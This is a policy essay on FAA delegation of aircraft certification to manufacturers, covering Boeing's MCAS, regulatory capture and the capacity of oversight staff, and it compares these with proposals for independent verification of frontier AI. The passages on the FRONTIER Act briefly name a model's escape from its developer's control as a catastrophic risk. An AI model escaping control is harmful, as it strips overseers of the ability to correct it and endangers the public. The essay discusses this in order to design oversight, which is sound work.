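Defenders deny that manufacturers certify themselves. "This is not self-certification," Elwell told a House panel in May 2019, according to Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company*. He said the FAA authorises only mature companies with a proven record and oversees them strictly. The Special Committee went further and described delegation as "multiplying the technical expertise focused on assuring an aircraft meets FAA standards". On this view, a unit member is an extra reviewer of evidence that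 the company must produce anyway.

Some analysts, as summarised by Brookings, also argue that manufacturers have an incentive to build safe aircraft. Air crashes tend to happen soon after a design error enters service, and investigators usually find the cause, so a manufacturer that skimps on safety will probably face the consequences. Brookings replies that these incentives did not stop Boeing from cutting corners on the MAX.

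The history of MCAS supports the claim about expertise but not the claim about incentives. Boeing's unit members knew enough to question the design, but the FAA did not benefit because they did not pass on what they knew.

### Time for novel and risky items

An FAA engineer who spends a day approving burn tests on cabin materials has one less day for a new flight control system. The Special Committee argued that designees should do the routine work so that the agency's staff can concentrate on safety-critical and novel features. It quoted FAA guidance that the agency's involvement adds less value when a capable and trusted designee can make the finding, and more when the designee is inexperienced.

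The FAA at first kept about half of the MAX's certification flight test plans (67 of 129) for itself. Carl Burleson (2019), a senior FAA official, told a Senate committee that the agency's engineers and test pilots put 110,000 hours into the project over five years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals about eleven people working full time for those five years.

The Special Committee considered it normal for the FAA to delegate more as its staff grew comfortable with the design, and noted that the agency had delegated the flight control system, including MCAS, only after several years of review. But having reviewed one version of a system for years is a poor reason to stop reviewing it if the manufacturer then changes it, as Boeing did with MCAS. Delegation frees staff for the riskiest items only if the FAA can tell when a seemingly familiar item has become risky again.

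Defenders also warn of higher costs and delays without delegation. Between 2013 and 2017 the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, the branch that approves designs and manufacturers, issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates and 10,340 new approvals to make parts, among other documents. Elwell told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the manufacturers' share of certification itself, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). In 2015 the FAA told the Inspector General that without the ODA, aircraft production and repair "would be unacceptably delayed", as AIN's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015) reported. The Special Committee pointed out that such a backlog would also delay designs that make flying safer.

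Congress accepted this reasoning. A 2018 law required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in an ODA holder's manual unless a limit was needed for safety and the public interest. In August 2020, seventeen months after the second MAX crash, the FAA (2020) wrote to congressional leaders that it was still preparing guidance for its staff on how to do so and how to remove unnecessary limits. Congress tightened the law four months later, but the FAA has kept extending delegation to new kinds of work. Its new ODA for certifying pilots and mechanics is meant to increase the number of tests and checks organisations can carry out, according to the FAA's *General ACODA Briefing*. The National Air Transportation Association, a trade body for aviation businesses, wants the agency to go further (NATA, *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135*, 2025).

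### How many people do the work

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* has the most recent counts. On 31 December 2025 there were 63 ODA holders under the Aircraft Certification Service and nine under Flight Standards, which is responsible for airlines and pilots. The FAA had 8,452 designees, including doctors who examine pilots, and 1,889 worked in aircraft certification. In January 2026 its aviation safety organisation employed 7,477 people. Only 57 non-supervisory inspectors covered the manufacture of large transport aircraft at the end of fiscal year 2025.

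The plan does not give a national total of unit members or a separate total for Aircraft Certification staff. Its figure of 1,889 designees probably leaves out most unit members, since Boeing alone had 1,399 (1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing) when the Special Committee reported in January 2020. The Committee compared the whole Aircraft Certification Service, which then had about 1,340 employees, with about 7,500 designees, or 5.6 for every employee.

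That ratio shows how heavily the FAA relies on outsiders, but not how much review it gains from them. Many unit members also do ordinary company work, and FAA employees spend part of their time supervising designees.

### The capacity multiplier

The capacity multiplier is the ratio of the findings a regulator can cover with delegation to the findings it could cover by doing every review itself. It depends on how much the regulator delegates and how long it takes to supervise the delegated work.

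Suppose the regulator has *H* hours and a full review of one finding takes *h* hours. Working alone, it can cover *H/h* findings. Now suppose it delegates a share *d* of the findings. The supervision ratio, *r*, is the time it spends supervising one delegated finding, divided by the time a full review would take. The average finding then costs the regulator

(1 − *d*)*h* + *drh* = *h*(1 − *d*(1 − *r*)) hours.

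Dividing *H* by this average gives the number of findings it can cover with delegation. Compared with *H/h*, the capacity multiplier is

1/(1 − *d*(1 − *r*)).

If the regulator delegates 90 per cent of findings and supervises each in a tenth of the time a full review would take, the multiplier is

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3.

If supervision takes three-tenths of the time, it falls to

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 1/0.37 ≈ 2.7.

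These inputs are illustrative. The value of *d* is close to the share of certification tasks done by people outside the FAA, which was over 90 per cent according to a 2013 government report that Brookings cites. The values of *r* are assumptions. The FAA spent 110,000 hours on the MAX. If delegation multiplied those hours by 5.3, a full government review would have taken about 580,000 hours. If it multiplied them by 2.7, a full review would have taken about 300,000.

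The supervision ratio limits the gain however much the regulator delegates. At *r* = 0.3, delegating every finding would give a multiplier of only 3.3. The gain also shrinks if the regulator keeps the hardest items, as the FAA intends to. If the delegated 90 per cent of findings would have taken only 60 per cent of the review time, *d* is effectively 0.6, and the multiplier at *r* = 0.1 is 2.2 instead of 5.3.

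Elwell's estimate implies a much larger gain. Adding 10,000 people to an Aircraft Certification staff of about 1,340 would make it 8.5 times as large. With *d* at 0.9, that multiplier requires a supervision ratio of about 0.02, which means supervising each finding in about one-fiftieth of the time needed to review it. So either the estimate was too high, it covered more than aircraft certification, the FAA delegated an even larger share, or its supervision was very thin.

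Thin supervision raises the multiplier because the formula counts findings covered, not defects caught. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a proposal for private regulators of AI, quotes a 2015 federal report on an FAA inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing personnel and reviewed the work of nine in a year. The formula would give that inspector a very high multiplier despite the lack of review.

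A simple extension brings in defects. Let *q* be the share of defects that a delegated review catches, relative to a full review by the regulator. If defects are spread evenly across the findings, delegation changes the number caught by a factor of

(1 − *d* + *dq*)/(1 − *d* + *dr*).

This is greater than 1 whenever *q* is greater than *r*. A company reviewer who catches half as many defects as a government engineer would still be worth having if supervision takes 30% as long as a full review. With *d* at 0.9, the two kinds of review together would catch about 1.5 times as many defects as the regulator could alone.

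This is a strong argument for delegation, but it assumes that findings the regulator cannot reach would otherwise go unreviewed. In aviation, they would delay the certificate instead. The calculation also counts every defect equally, although one like MCAS matters more than many loose cabin fittings.

### The safety record

Defenders also cite aviation's safety record. Elwell told the senators that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades", and WORLD's *U.S. officials defend FAA safety record* quotes him calling it "part of the fabric" of how aviation became as safe as it is. The Special Committee opened its report with the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. In 2012 and again in 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more.

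The figures don't show that delegation caused the improvement. The Committee credited technology, training, procedures and oversight together. The starting year was also exceptionally bad, because the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 killed 340 people in May and July 1996.

A larger problem is that the rate covers only US airlines. Both MAX crashes fell within fiscal year 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019, but the rate for that year was still 0.6 because neither airline was American. A rate that excludes the worst recent certification failure is weak evidence about certification. It also includes deaths unrelated to aircraft design, such as those in the January 2025 collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near Washington.

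It is not even clear how much delegation grew. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counted 13,400 individual designees and 180 organisations in 2004, according to AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program*. The FAA counted far fewer designees in 2025, at 8,452. The fall may only mean that companies' units have replaced individuals, since neither figure appears to count all the employees inside authorised organisations. There is also no period since the 1920s without delegation to compare with, and Canada and the European Union use forms of it too.

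Flying on US airlines became extremely safe while private employees did much of the certification work, so heavy delegation is compatible with a very good safety record. The Government Accountability Office also found no systematic safety problems in 2004, although it criticised the FAA for supervising designees inconsistently.

### The parallel case for AI

The same argument could apply to frontier AI. A developer's researchers know how they trained a model and where its behaviour surprised them. They already have the access to internal systems that an outside reviewer must negotiate. They could also examine a model at intervals during training, when the company can still change course easily. A government body such as CAISI might delegate routine checks, such as whether the company ran an agreed test on the version of the model it plans to release. Government staff could then concentrate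 on unfamiliar capabilities and on the evidence behind a company's most important safety claims.

Scarcity may be a better argument for delegation in AI than in aviation. When the FAA runs short of engineers, aircraft wait for their certificates. An AI developer in the United States needs no such certificate, so when outside reviewers are scarce, it can release a model that few or none of them have examined. A review by authorised employees would then often add to outside scrutiny, as the calculation about defects assumes, instead of replacing it.

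This case extends aviation's practice to AI by analogy. Nobody appears to have proposed, at least in the research literature, that a government authorise AI company employees to make findings on its behalf. *Certified Safe* (2024) comes close by borrowing from aircraft certification. It treats developing a frontier model as broadly similar to developing a new aeroplane, and sets out a timeline of tasks for the developer applying for certification and for a new federal agency that would approve its models. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* would instead have governments license private regulators, and blames the MAX crashes on the FAA's delegation to companies such as Boeing.

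Two other proposals consider delegation to AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines AI agents taking over work from a company's staff, and suggests that developers disclose which major go/no-go decisions they reserve for people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. Reserving decisions in this way resembles the FAA's choice of retained items, except that the people who decide would act only for their employer. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) uses American administrative law to work out when governments might hand decisions to AI systems, and favours limited delegation subject to review. It too assumes that regulators will need help to keep up. AI tools might lower the supervision ratio by helping officials check a company's findings, but officials would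 then have to spend time checking the tools.

Nobody knows what the supervision ratio, *r*, would be for a frontier model. If officials had to repeat most of an evaluation to trust a company's finding, *r* would approach 1 and the gain would disappear. Coverage also depends on the size of the government's own team. With a multiplier of 2.7, ten government reviewers could cover as many findings as 27 working without delegation, but only if the ten know enough to judge the work they supervise.

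## The case that delegation hollows out the regulator

A regulator is hollowed out when it loses the staff, knowledge or information it needs to judge the work it has delegated. Some FAA engineers argue that delegation worsens the shortage of qualified reviewers it is meant to relieve. When an agency stops reviewing designs, it has less reason to hire and train people who can, and after some years it can no longer tell whether its designees do the job well.

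The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. The committee's Democratic staff based it on interviews with seven named engineers and managers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE Aviation. These witnesses volunteered, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues', but an FAA staff survey and the Inspector General's audits support parts of what they said.

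Before the FAA adopted the 2005 rule, the engineers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, predicted in a comment that the new approach would in time make flying less safe. In 2008 Tomaso DiPaolo of the union told *The Seattle Times* that the ODA "hands the keys over to the companies".

### Loss of staff and skill

Until 2009 the FAA's certification office in Seattle oversaw Boeing's new designs. When Boeing moved to the ODA that year, the FAA gave the job to a new Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office. *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, a paper Mike Dostert wrote as an FAA engineer, compares the two. The Seattle office had many flight-control specialists, some of them senior. The new office had two for all of Boeing's programmes, both on a low pay grade and neither with a background in flight controls or the 737's systems. According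 to Brookings, the task force that investigated the MAX for the FAA similarly reported that two FAA employees who were relatively unfamiliar with the underlying systems reviewed Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

Boeing's unit had between 1,400 and 1,500 members in the years after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff collected three headcounts for the office that supervised them.

| Date | All FAA staff in the office | Engineers | Unit members per engineer |
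|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | not stated | 24 | 58–63 |
| February 2021 | 47 | 25 | 56–60 |
| 25 October 2021 | 53 | 31 | 45–48 |

The two later counts of engineers include technical project managers, so the office may have gained fewer engineers than the table suggests. The same staff also had to make the findings on retained items, which left them less time for supervision.

Vacancies explain only part of the shortage, because the office would have been small even with every post filled. Dostert put its authorised staffing at four managers and a little over 40 others. The Inspector General's auditors interviewed 24 managers and staff there, and 15 were worried about staffing. They described high turnover and too few software engineers, systems analysts and human-factors specialists. When the FAA certified the MAX, the office had no dedicated human-factors specialist. The agency had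 left specialist posts empty before. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a sociological study of aircraft certification, describes a 1990s programme to give the FAA its own experts in advanced fields. The agency identified 23 fields, authorised 11 posts and filled eight.

In January 2025 the FAA had about 53 safety inspectors at the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, up from 24 before a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, according to The Air Current. Its target was 55. These inspectors check how Boeing builds aircraft rather than how it designs them. The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) reports extra certification engineers and new systems-engineering expertise for supervising ODA holders, although the agency lost more safety engineers than it hired in fiscal year 2025.

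Low staffing does not by itself show that delegation caused the loss. Dostert argues that managers chose it. He says the number of certification projects stayed level while the Aircraft Certification Service created a new organisation of about 50 people and left its field offices as they were. Training records also suggest that management choices played a part. Downer notes that when the Government Accountability Office examined the records of 90 certification engineers in 2004, it found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken courses in management and supervision instead.

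But the skill gap is older than the ODA. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the tests. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees for each FAA employee in the two main certification branches rose from about 3 to 11, and in some specialties it passed 30. So cause and effect probably run both ways, with engineers delegating systems they do not understand and then having no opportunity to learn them.

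### Information that arrives already filtered

Before the ODA, each designated engineer had an adviser at the FAA with similar expertise, and the two spoke directly. Michael Collins, who worked at the agency for 29 years, told the Senate staff that when FAA engineers found a fault, they took it to the designee and the two sides worked out a compliant design together. According to Dostert, Boeing later required unit members to get permission before contacting the FAA. A manager of General Electric's ODA told Dostert that the FAA's New England office had also asked the company not to let unit members call, because the office had nobody free to answer questions.

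Delegation can let important safety information get lost, as the Boeing 787's battery shows. An FAA special condition required the design of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries to rule out any uncontrolled, self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure. The agency delegated certification of the battery installation to Boeing's unit, which found the design compliant. Batteries then failed on two 787s, releasing smoke and flammable electrolyte, and the FAA grounded the model. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2014 that Boeing's unit members and the FAA's certification engineers had not communicated key assumptions and risks about overheating. As a result, nobody ran tests that would have shown whether the battery met the special condition.

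Joe Jacobsen, an FAA engineer who had spent 11 years at Boeing, believes missing information also explains why the FAA approved MCAS. He estimated that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the reliance on one sensor if Boeing had briefed them on the design. Dostert says a first-year engineering student would have seen it. Both men already knew why the aircraft had crashed, which makes a fault look more obvious than it was. But even Dostert, one of the sharpest critics of the FAA's staffing, denies that a lack of technical competence caused the grounding of either the 787 or the MAX. If he is right, the FAA still had people who could have caught the flaw in MCAS, but they never saw the design.

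Manufacturers can also withhold information from a regulator when delegation is not involved. According to the former Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked Boeing in 2014 about incidents in which 737 crews had responded badly when the autothrottle disconnected. He said that he and a colleague found five more incidents that might have had the same cause, and that their managers decided not to report them. ODA unit members represent the FAA, not the European agency, so the ODA played no part in that decision.

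### Managers who side with the applicant

The FAA did receive part of the warning about the 787's battery. One of its technical specialists reported that a battery without a fireproof enclosure could cause a catastrophic fire, and proposed a steel box vented to the outside of the aircraft. Collins told the Senate staff that FAA managers overruled the specialist and delegated the battery to Boeing. After the fires, the FAA required such a box.

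Collins gave other examples. At least 13 FAA engineers, a pilot and four managers objected to the way the agency assessed the MAX's rudder controls, and it certified the aircraft anyway. It also accepted a fuel-pump circuit on the MAX against an engineer's advice, though it had made Airbus modify the equivalent part of the A320neo. The rudder and fuel-pump disputes are hard to judge from one side's account, because managers have to settle disagreements between specialists and are sometimes right to overrule one. The battery case is stronger because the agency later adopted the specialist's solution.

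Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago developed a theory of this behaviour, known as regulatory capture, in the 1970s. An industry comes to dominate the agency that regulates it, often because the agency depends on the industry for information. This is different from a loss of staff or knowledge. The FAA's specialist understood the battery well enough, and hiring ten more like him would not have helped if the same managers could overrule them all.

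Some of the pressure on managers came from formal policy. In 2012 an advisory committee that an FAA manager co-chaired with industry trade groups recommended making full use of delegation. Dostert says the manager later worked for the manufacturers' trade association and then returned to run the FAA's aviation safety organisation. From 2016 the agency and industry scored ODA holders on a joint scorecard. One of its goals was to reduce each year the share of compliance faults that the FAA found rather than the company. That share falls when companies get better at finding their own mistakes, but also when the FAA stops looking. Dostert adds that senior managers' bonuses depended partly on meeting industry's schedules, though he attributes this only to an unnamed "reliable source".

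Congress added to the pressure in 2018 by passing an act that told the FAA to delegate fully unless it could justify a limit. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) quotes Doug Anderson, a former lawyer in the office of the FAA's chief counsel, who told *The New York Times* that the act "mandated regulatory capture". He meant that the law now required the agency to do what captured managers might have chosen to do.

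The FAA's survey of its own safety staff in late 2019 suggests that the witnesses were not alone. Of the respondents, 49 per cent believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them. Opinion was less one-sided on delegation itself, with 43 per cent saying that the FAA delegated too much.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

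In his 2010 article *Trust and Technology*, Downer offers a different explanation of why the FAA delegates. He claims that a regulator cannot judge a modern aircraft directly, however many engineers it employs.

He illustrates this with one of the many tests on a single component, the engine. Engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into it while it is running. The birds have to strike where the engine is most vulnerable, so somebody must decide where that is. It is usually the leading edge of a fan blade, but on some engines it may be the blade's root or tip, and changing the bird's speed or weight can shift it. The FAA chose 200 knots and argued that a faster bird would strain the blade less. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted this because airliners may fly at 250 knots at the heights where birds are common. No regulation can settle such questions in advance. The people best placed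 to answer them have worked on that engine for years and know things about it that they could not fully write down.

The FAA therefore leaves the technical questions to the manufacturer's engineers and asks questions about those engineers that it can answer itself: whether they are competent, whether their colleagues respect them, and whether they would report a problem that might hurt their careers. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. FAA staff learn the answers through constant contact with the industry, including gossip about whose work is sound and which designs worry people. They must know the field well enough to follow an argument between people who can design a flight-control system, even if they couldn't design one themselves.

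If Downer is right, hiring alone will not produce a regulator that judges every design for itself. The agency's most valuable knowledge is its acquaintance with individual engineers, and the ODA reduced that acquaintance. Downer wrote about designees whom the FAA selected, trained and supervised one by one, whereas under the ODA the company selects them. The Inspector General warned in 2011 that companies could appoint people with poor qualifications or a record of poor performance. HeraldNet's *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification* reports that the FAA's own Boeing office complained ten years later that this was happening. Downer's argument therefore supports delegation in general but counts against the version the FAA adopted.

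Defenders of the ODA can answer that a regulator able to judge an engineer can also judge a company. In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the FAA assess the competence and integrity of manufacturers' design organisations instead of looking for problems in particular designs. But a company is harder to judge because it controls much more of what outsiders learn about it than one engineer does, and information about MCAS got lost inside an organisation that the FAA had judged fit.

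They also say that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, few bought its successor, and the company eventually merged with Boeing. Downer finds this credible but incomplete. A manufacturer whose future depends on a new model may accept more risk than the public would, and if self-interest were enough, certification would be unnecessary.

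The FAA engineers' evidence also limits Downer's claim. A government specialist saw that the 787's battery needed a fireproof box, and Jacobsen did not need inside experience of MCAS to object to its single sensor. Outsiders who see a design can apparently judge basic questions about it, such as whether one failure can cause a disaster. Downer's argument is more convincing for systems like the 747-400's flight management computers, which the FAA's engineers admitted they did not understand.

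### How many defects slip through

The earlier multiplier formula counted how many findings a regulator could cover. A similar calculation shows what delegation may cost in missed defects. Suppose that a full government review catches 90 per cent of defects and that a designee under pressure from an employer catches 60 per cent. Suppose also that the FAA's supervision catches a fifth of what the designee misses. The share of defects that escapes a delegated review is then

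0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the regulator delegates 90 per cent of the findings and reviews the rest itself, the share that escapes overall is

0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.298.

In this hypothetical example, about 30 per cent of defects slip through, compared with 10 per cent if the government reviewed everything. The detection rates are invented, but the share of work delegated is realistic. In 2015 the Inspector General reported that one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft, according to POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*.

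The designee's catch rate matters most. Raising it from 60 to 80 per cent cuts the share of defects missed from 30 per cent to 15. The same 20-point improvement in supervision cuts the share missed only to 23 per cent, and delegating 70 per cent of the findings instead of 90 cuts it to 25. Delegation matches full government review when the designee's catch rate is 87.5 per cent. Above that rate, delegation does better because two people have looked at each delegated item.

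Nobody has measured this rate for design findings, and the closest evidence concerns finished aircraft. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) says it saw "comparable production quality findings" from both over eight months, which suggests the gap between company and government inspectors is small. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them with its own, and checking an aircraft against an approved design leaves less room for judgement than deciding whether the design is safe.

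Hollowing out would also reduce the share of defects that supervision and the FAA's own engineers catch. If supervision caught none, 37 per cent of defects would escape. If the engineers also lost so much skill that they caught only 60 per cent, the same as the designees, 40 per cent would escape with or without delegation. Ending delegation would then bring no benefit until the agency had retrained its staff, and a hollowed-out regulator could correctly report that its designees did no worse than its own engineers would.

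The comparison with 10 per cent also assumes that the government could review everything. Suppose it has only enough hours for its role in the delegated system, where supervision takes a tenth as long as a full review. Without designees, it could review about 19 per cent of the findings in those hours. If the rest went unreviewed, 83 per cent of defects would escape, and even a badly pressured designee would be a great improvement. In aviation, doing without designees would cause delays rather than leave findings unreviewed.

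### The staff the FAA has never had

Defenders of delegation question whether the FAA could find enough reviewers to do the work itself. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that replacing the manufacturers' share of the work would take 10,000 more employees. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a defence of delegation on the aviation blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more, but gives no source for either figure.

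Dostert rejects the estimate of 10,000. He points out that the Seattle office certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with fewer people than it later had, even without counting the new Boeing office. This is good evidence that the FAA could supervise Boeing more closely without an enormous increase in staff, but designees did much of the work on those aircraft too, so it doesn't show that the agency could certify aircraft without them.

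His own proposals keep designees. He would take back large parts of the ODA's authority, let the FAA choose individual engineers again, and add 100 safety engineers across the Aircraft Certification Service. Teams of senior specialists would decide which items the FAA retains, and only a review board could later delegate those items. FAA engineers would read every system safety assessment. Even in 1980, long before the ODA, the FAA's main certification branches had about three designees per staff member.

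## The case for independent or government reviewers instead

Dostert would keep the manufacturers' designees but let the FAA choose them, as it once did. Other critics of self-review agree that a government short of experts needs help, but they want that help to come from people not employed by the company under review. In AI policy, they have proposed independent auditors, government-licensed private bodies, and federal reviewers.

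### Auditors from outside the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public cannot judge a developer's safety from what the company publishes, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Somebody therefore has to see the confidential material and report on it. The paper argues against leaving this to the companies, because firms in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". It also argues against relying on governments alone, since they may lack the expertise, staff and agility.

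The 737 MAX case gives reason to distrust self-review, because investigators found no sign that members of Boeing's delegated certification unit had told the FAA about the alarming simulator test of MCAS. An outside auditor would have had no career at Boeing to protect, but would first have had to find the test result in the company's internal documents.

The proposal therefore depends on access as much as on independence. Auditors would examine the models' internals and training, read governance records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. At the highest level,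 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an independent auditor could not promise to catch a company that misled it as Boeing misled the FAA about pilot training.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. This would help with late redesigns like that of MCAS if the auditor learned of the change, so they would combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

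More than 40 people contributed to the paper, and several of them work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Compulsory audits would bring those organisations work. That is a reason for caution about the claim that the supply of good auditors can grow fast, though it doesn't weaken the argument against self-review.

### Which reviews need the government

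In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to work out which AI reviews a government should do itself. They split each audit into three steps: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where the information was sensitive, where compliance was costly to verify, and where the risks were uncertain or could seriously harm third parties. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies assessed only the auditors.

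Under this pattern, government staff would run the safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require some access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's governance and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

The study describes who conducts audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. An arrangement may be common because it is cheap or because the industry lobbied for it. The description of aviation also reflects the FAA's formal powers more than the work it does itself, since people outside the agency carry out most certification tasks. A regulator can have a role at every step and still know too little about a critical system, as the FAA did with MCAS.

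### Private bodies under licence

Dean Ball, one of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a voluntary version of private review in 2025. The government would authorise and oversee private certifiers, and developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers could not stop a release, because a developer could always stay outside the scheme. The legal protection would encourage companies to seek a certificate, but also to look for the least demanding certifier.

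The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make review compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. As introduced, it would have independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government, assess developers' safety practices. A developer would have to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Probably only a handful of companies qualify.

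An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods they would use. An IVO would lose its licence if it seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could avoid this only by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer then failed to carry out, which gives it a strong reason to document the faults it finds.

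The developer chooses its own IVO. The bill separately requires an annual audit of whether a company has followed its published safety framework, and bars the company from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding disclosures.

The annual audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises, whereas the IVO has to judge whether the promised safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack or an escape from its developer's control.

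That is a much broader judgement than a compliance finding in aviation. Two competent IVOs could disagree about how much good a model will do, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wants lawmakers to settle first what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

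Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, sees the bill's flexibility as a strength. It argues that a law that fixed one testing method would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers can keep improving theirs and the government can drop those whose work fails. Dropping bad verifiers works better when failures are frequent and visible than when they are rare disasters. If a weak IVO's clients go five years without a catastrophe, its record looks the same as a rigorous competitor's. The bill also shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The threat of losing the licence therefore has to be their main incentive to be rigorous.

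### What an IVO does when it finds a problem

The IVO is entitled to access a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and must state in its report any material limit on that access. It reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It needs nobody's permission to tell the government what it has found, whereas Boeing's unit members usually reached the FAA through the company's own administrator.

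Suppose an IVO judges a developer's safeguards adequate in March, and in May the developer gives its model new abilities that make those safeguards inadequate. Once the IVO concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer has seven days to describe its remedy to the IVO, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on it. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The developer's formal answer can therefore reach the government up to four weeks after the IVO's conclusion, and the model may stay in use throughout.

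If the IVO believes the danger is present or impending, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The IVO cannot block anything itself, and its regular reports need not coincide with the developer's launches.

The emergency power therefore does not cover safeguards that are inadequate but do not yet threaten an imminent catastrophe. In those cases, a developer must still say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the Commerce Department could write rules that compel corrective action. Fathom and Trahan both want the government to have more ways to act at this earlier stage. In November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards and would expand independent verification, according to Broadband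 Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### The bill's prospects and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had released a summary of her revisions but no new text. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may favour a stricter version, but none of the three speakers at the panel Keith covered was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

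Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, which makes it the first state to require annual independent audits of whether frontier developers comply with their safeguards. The audits start in 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law. The requirement resembles the FRONTIER Act's annual audit more than its IVO review because it checks compliance. An auditor can therefore pass a company that faithfully follows a weak plan, a limit also seen in aviation with the 737 MAX.

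A few states, including California, have adopted the IVO approach, according to AI policy writer Anton Leicht. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits. Trahan's revisions would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal act does. A state could then keep or create a stricter audit, though developers might have to satisfy several sets of reviewers with the same few experts.

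### Government reviewers

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced in November 2026. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and to information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

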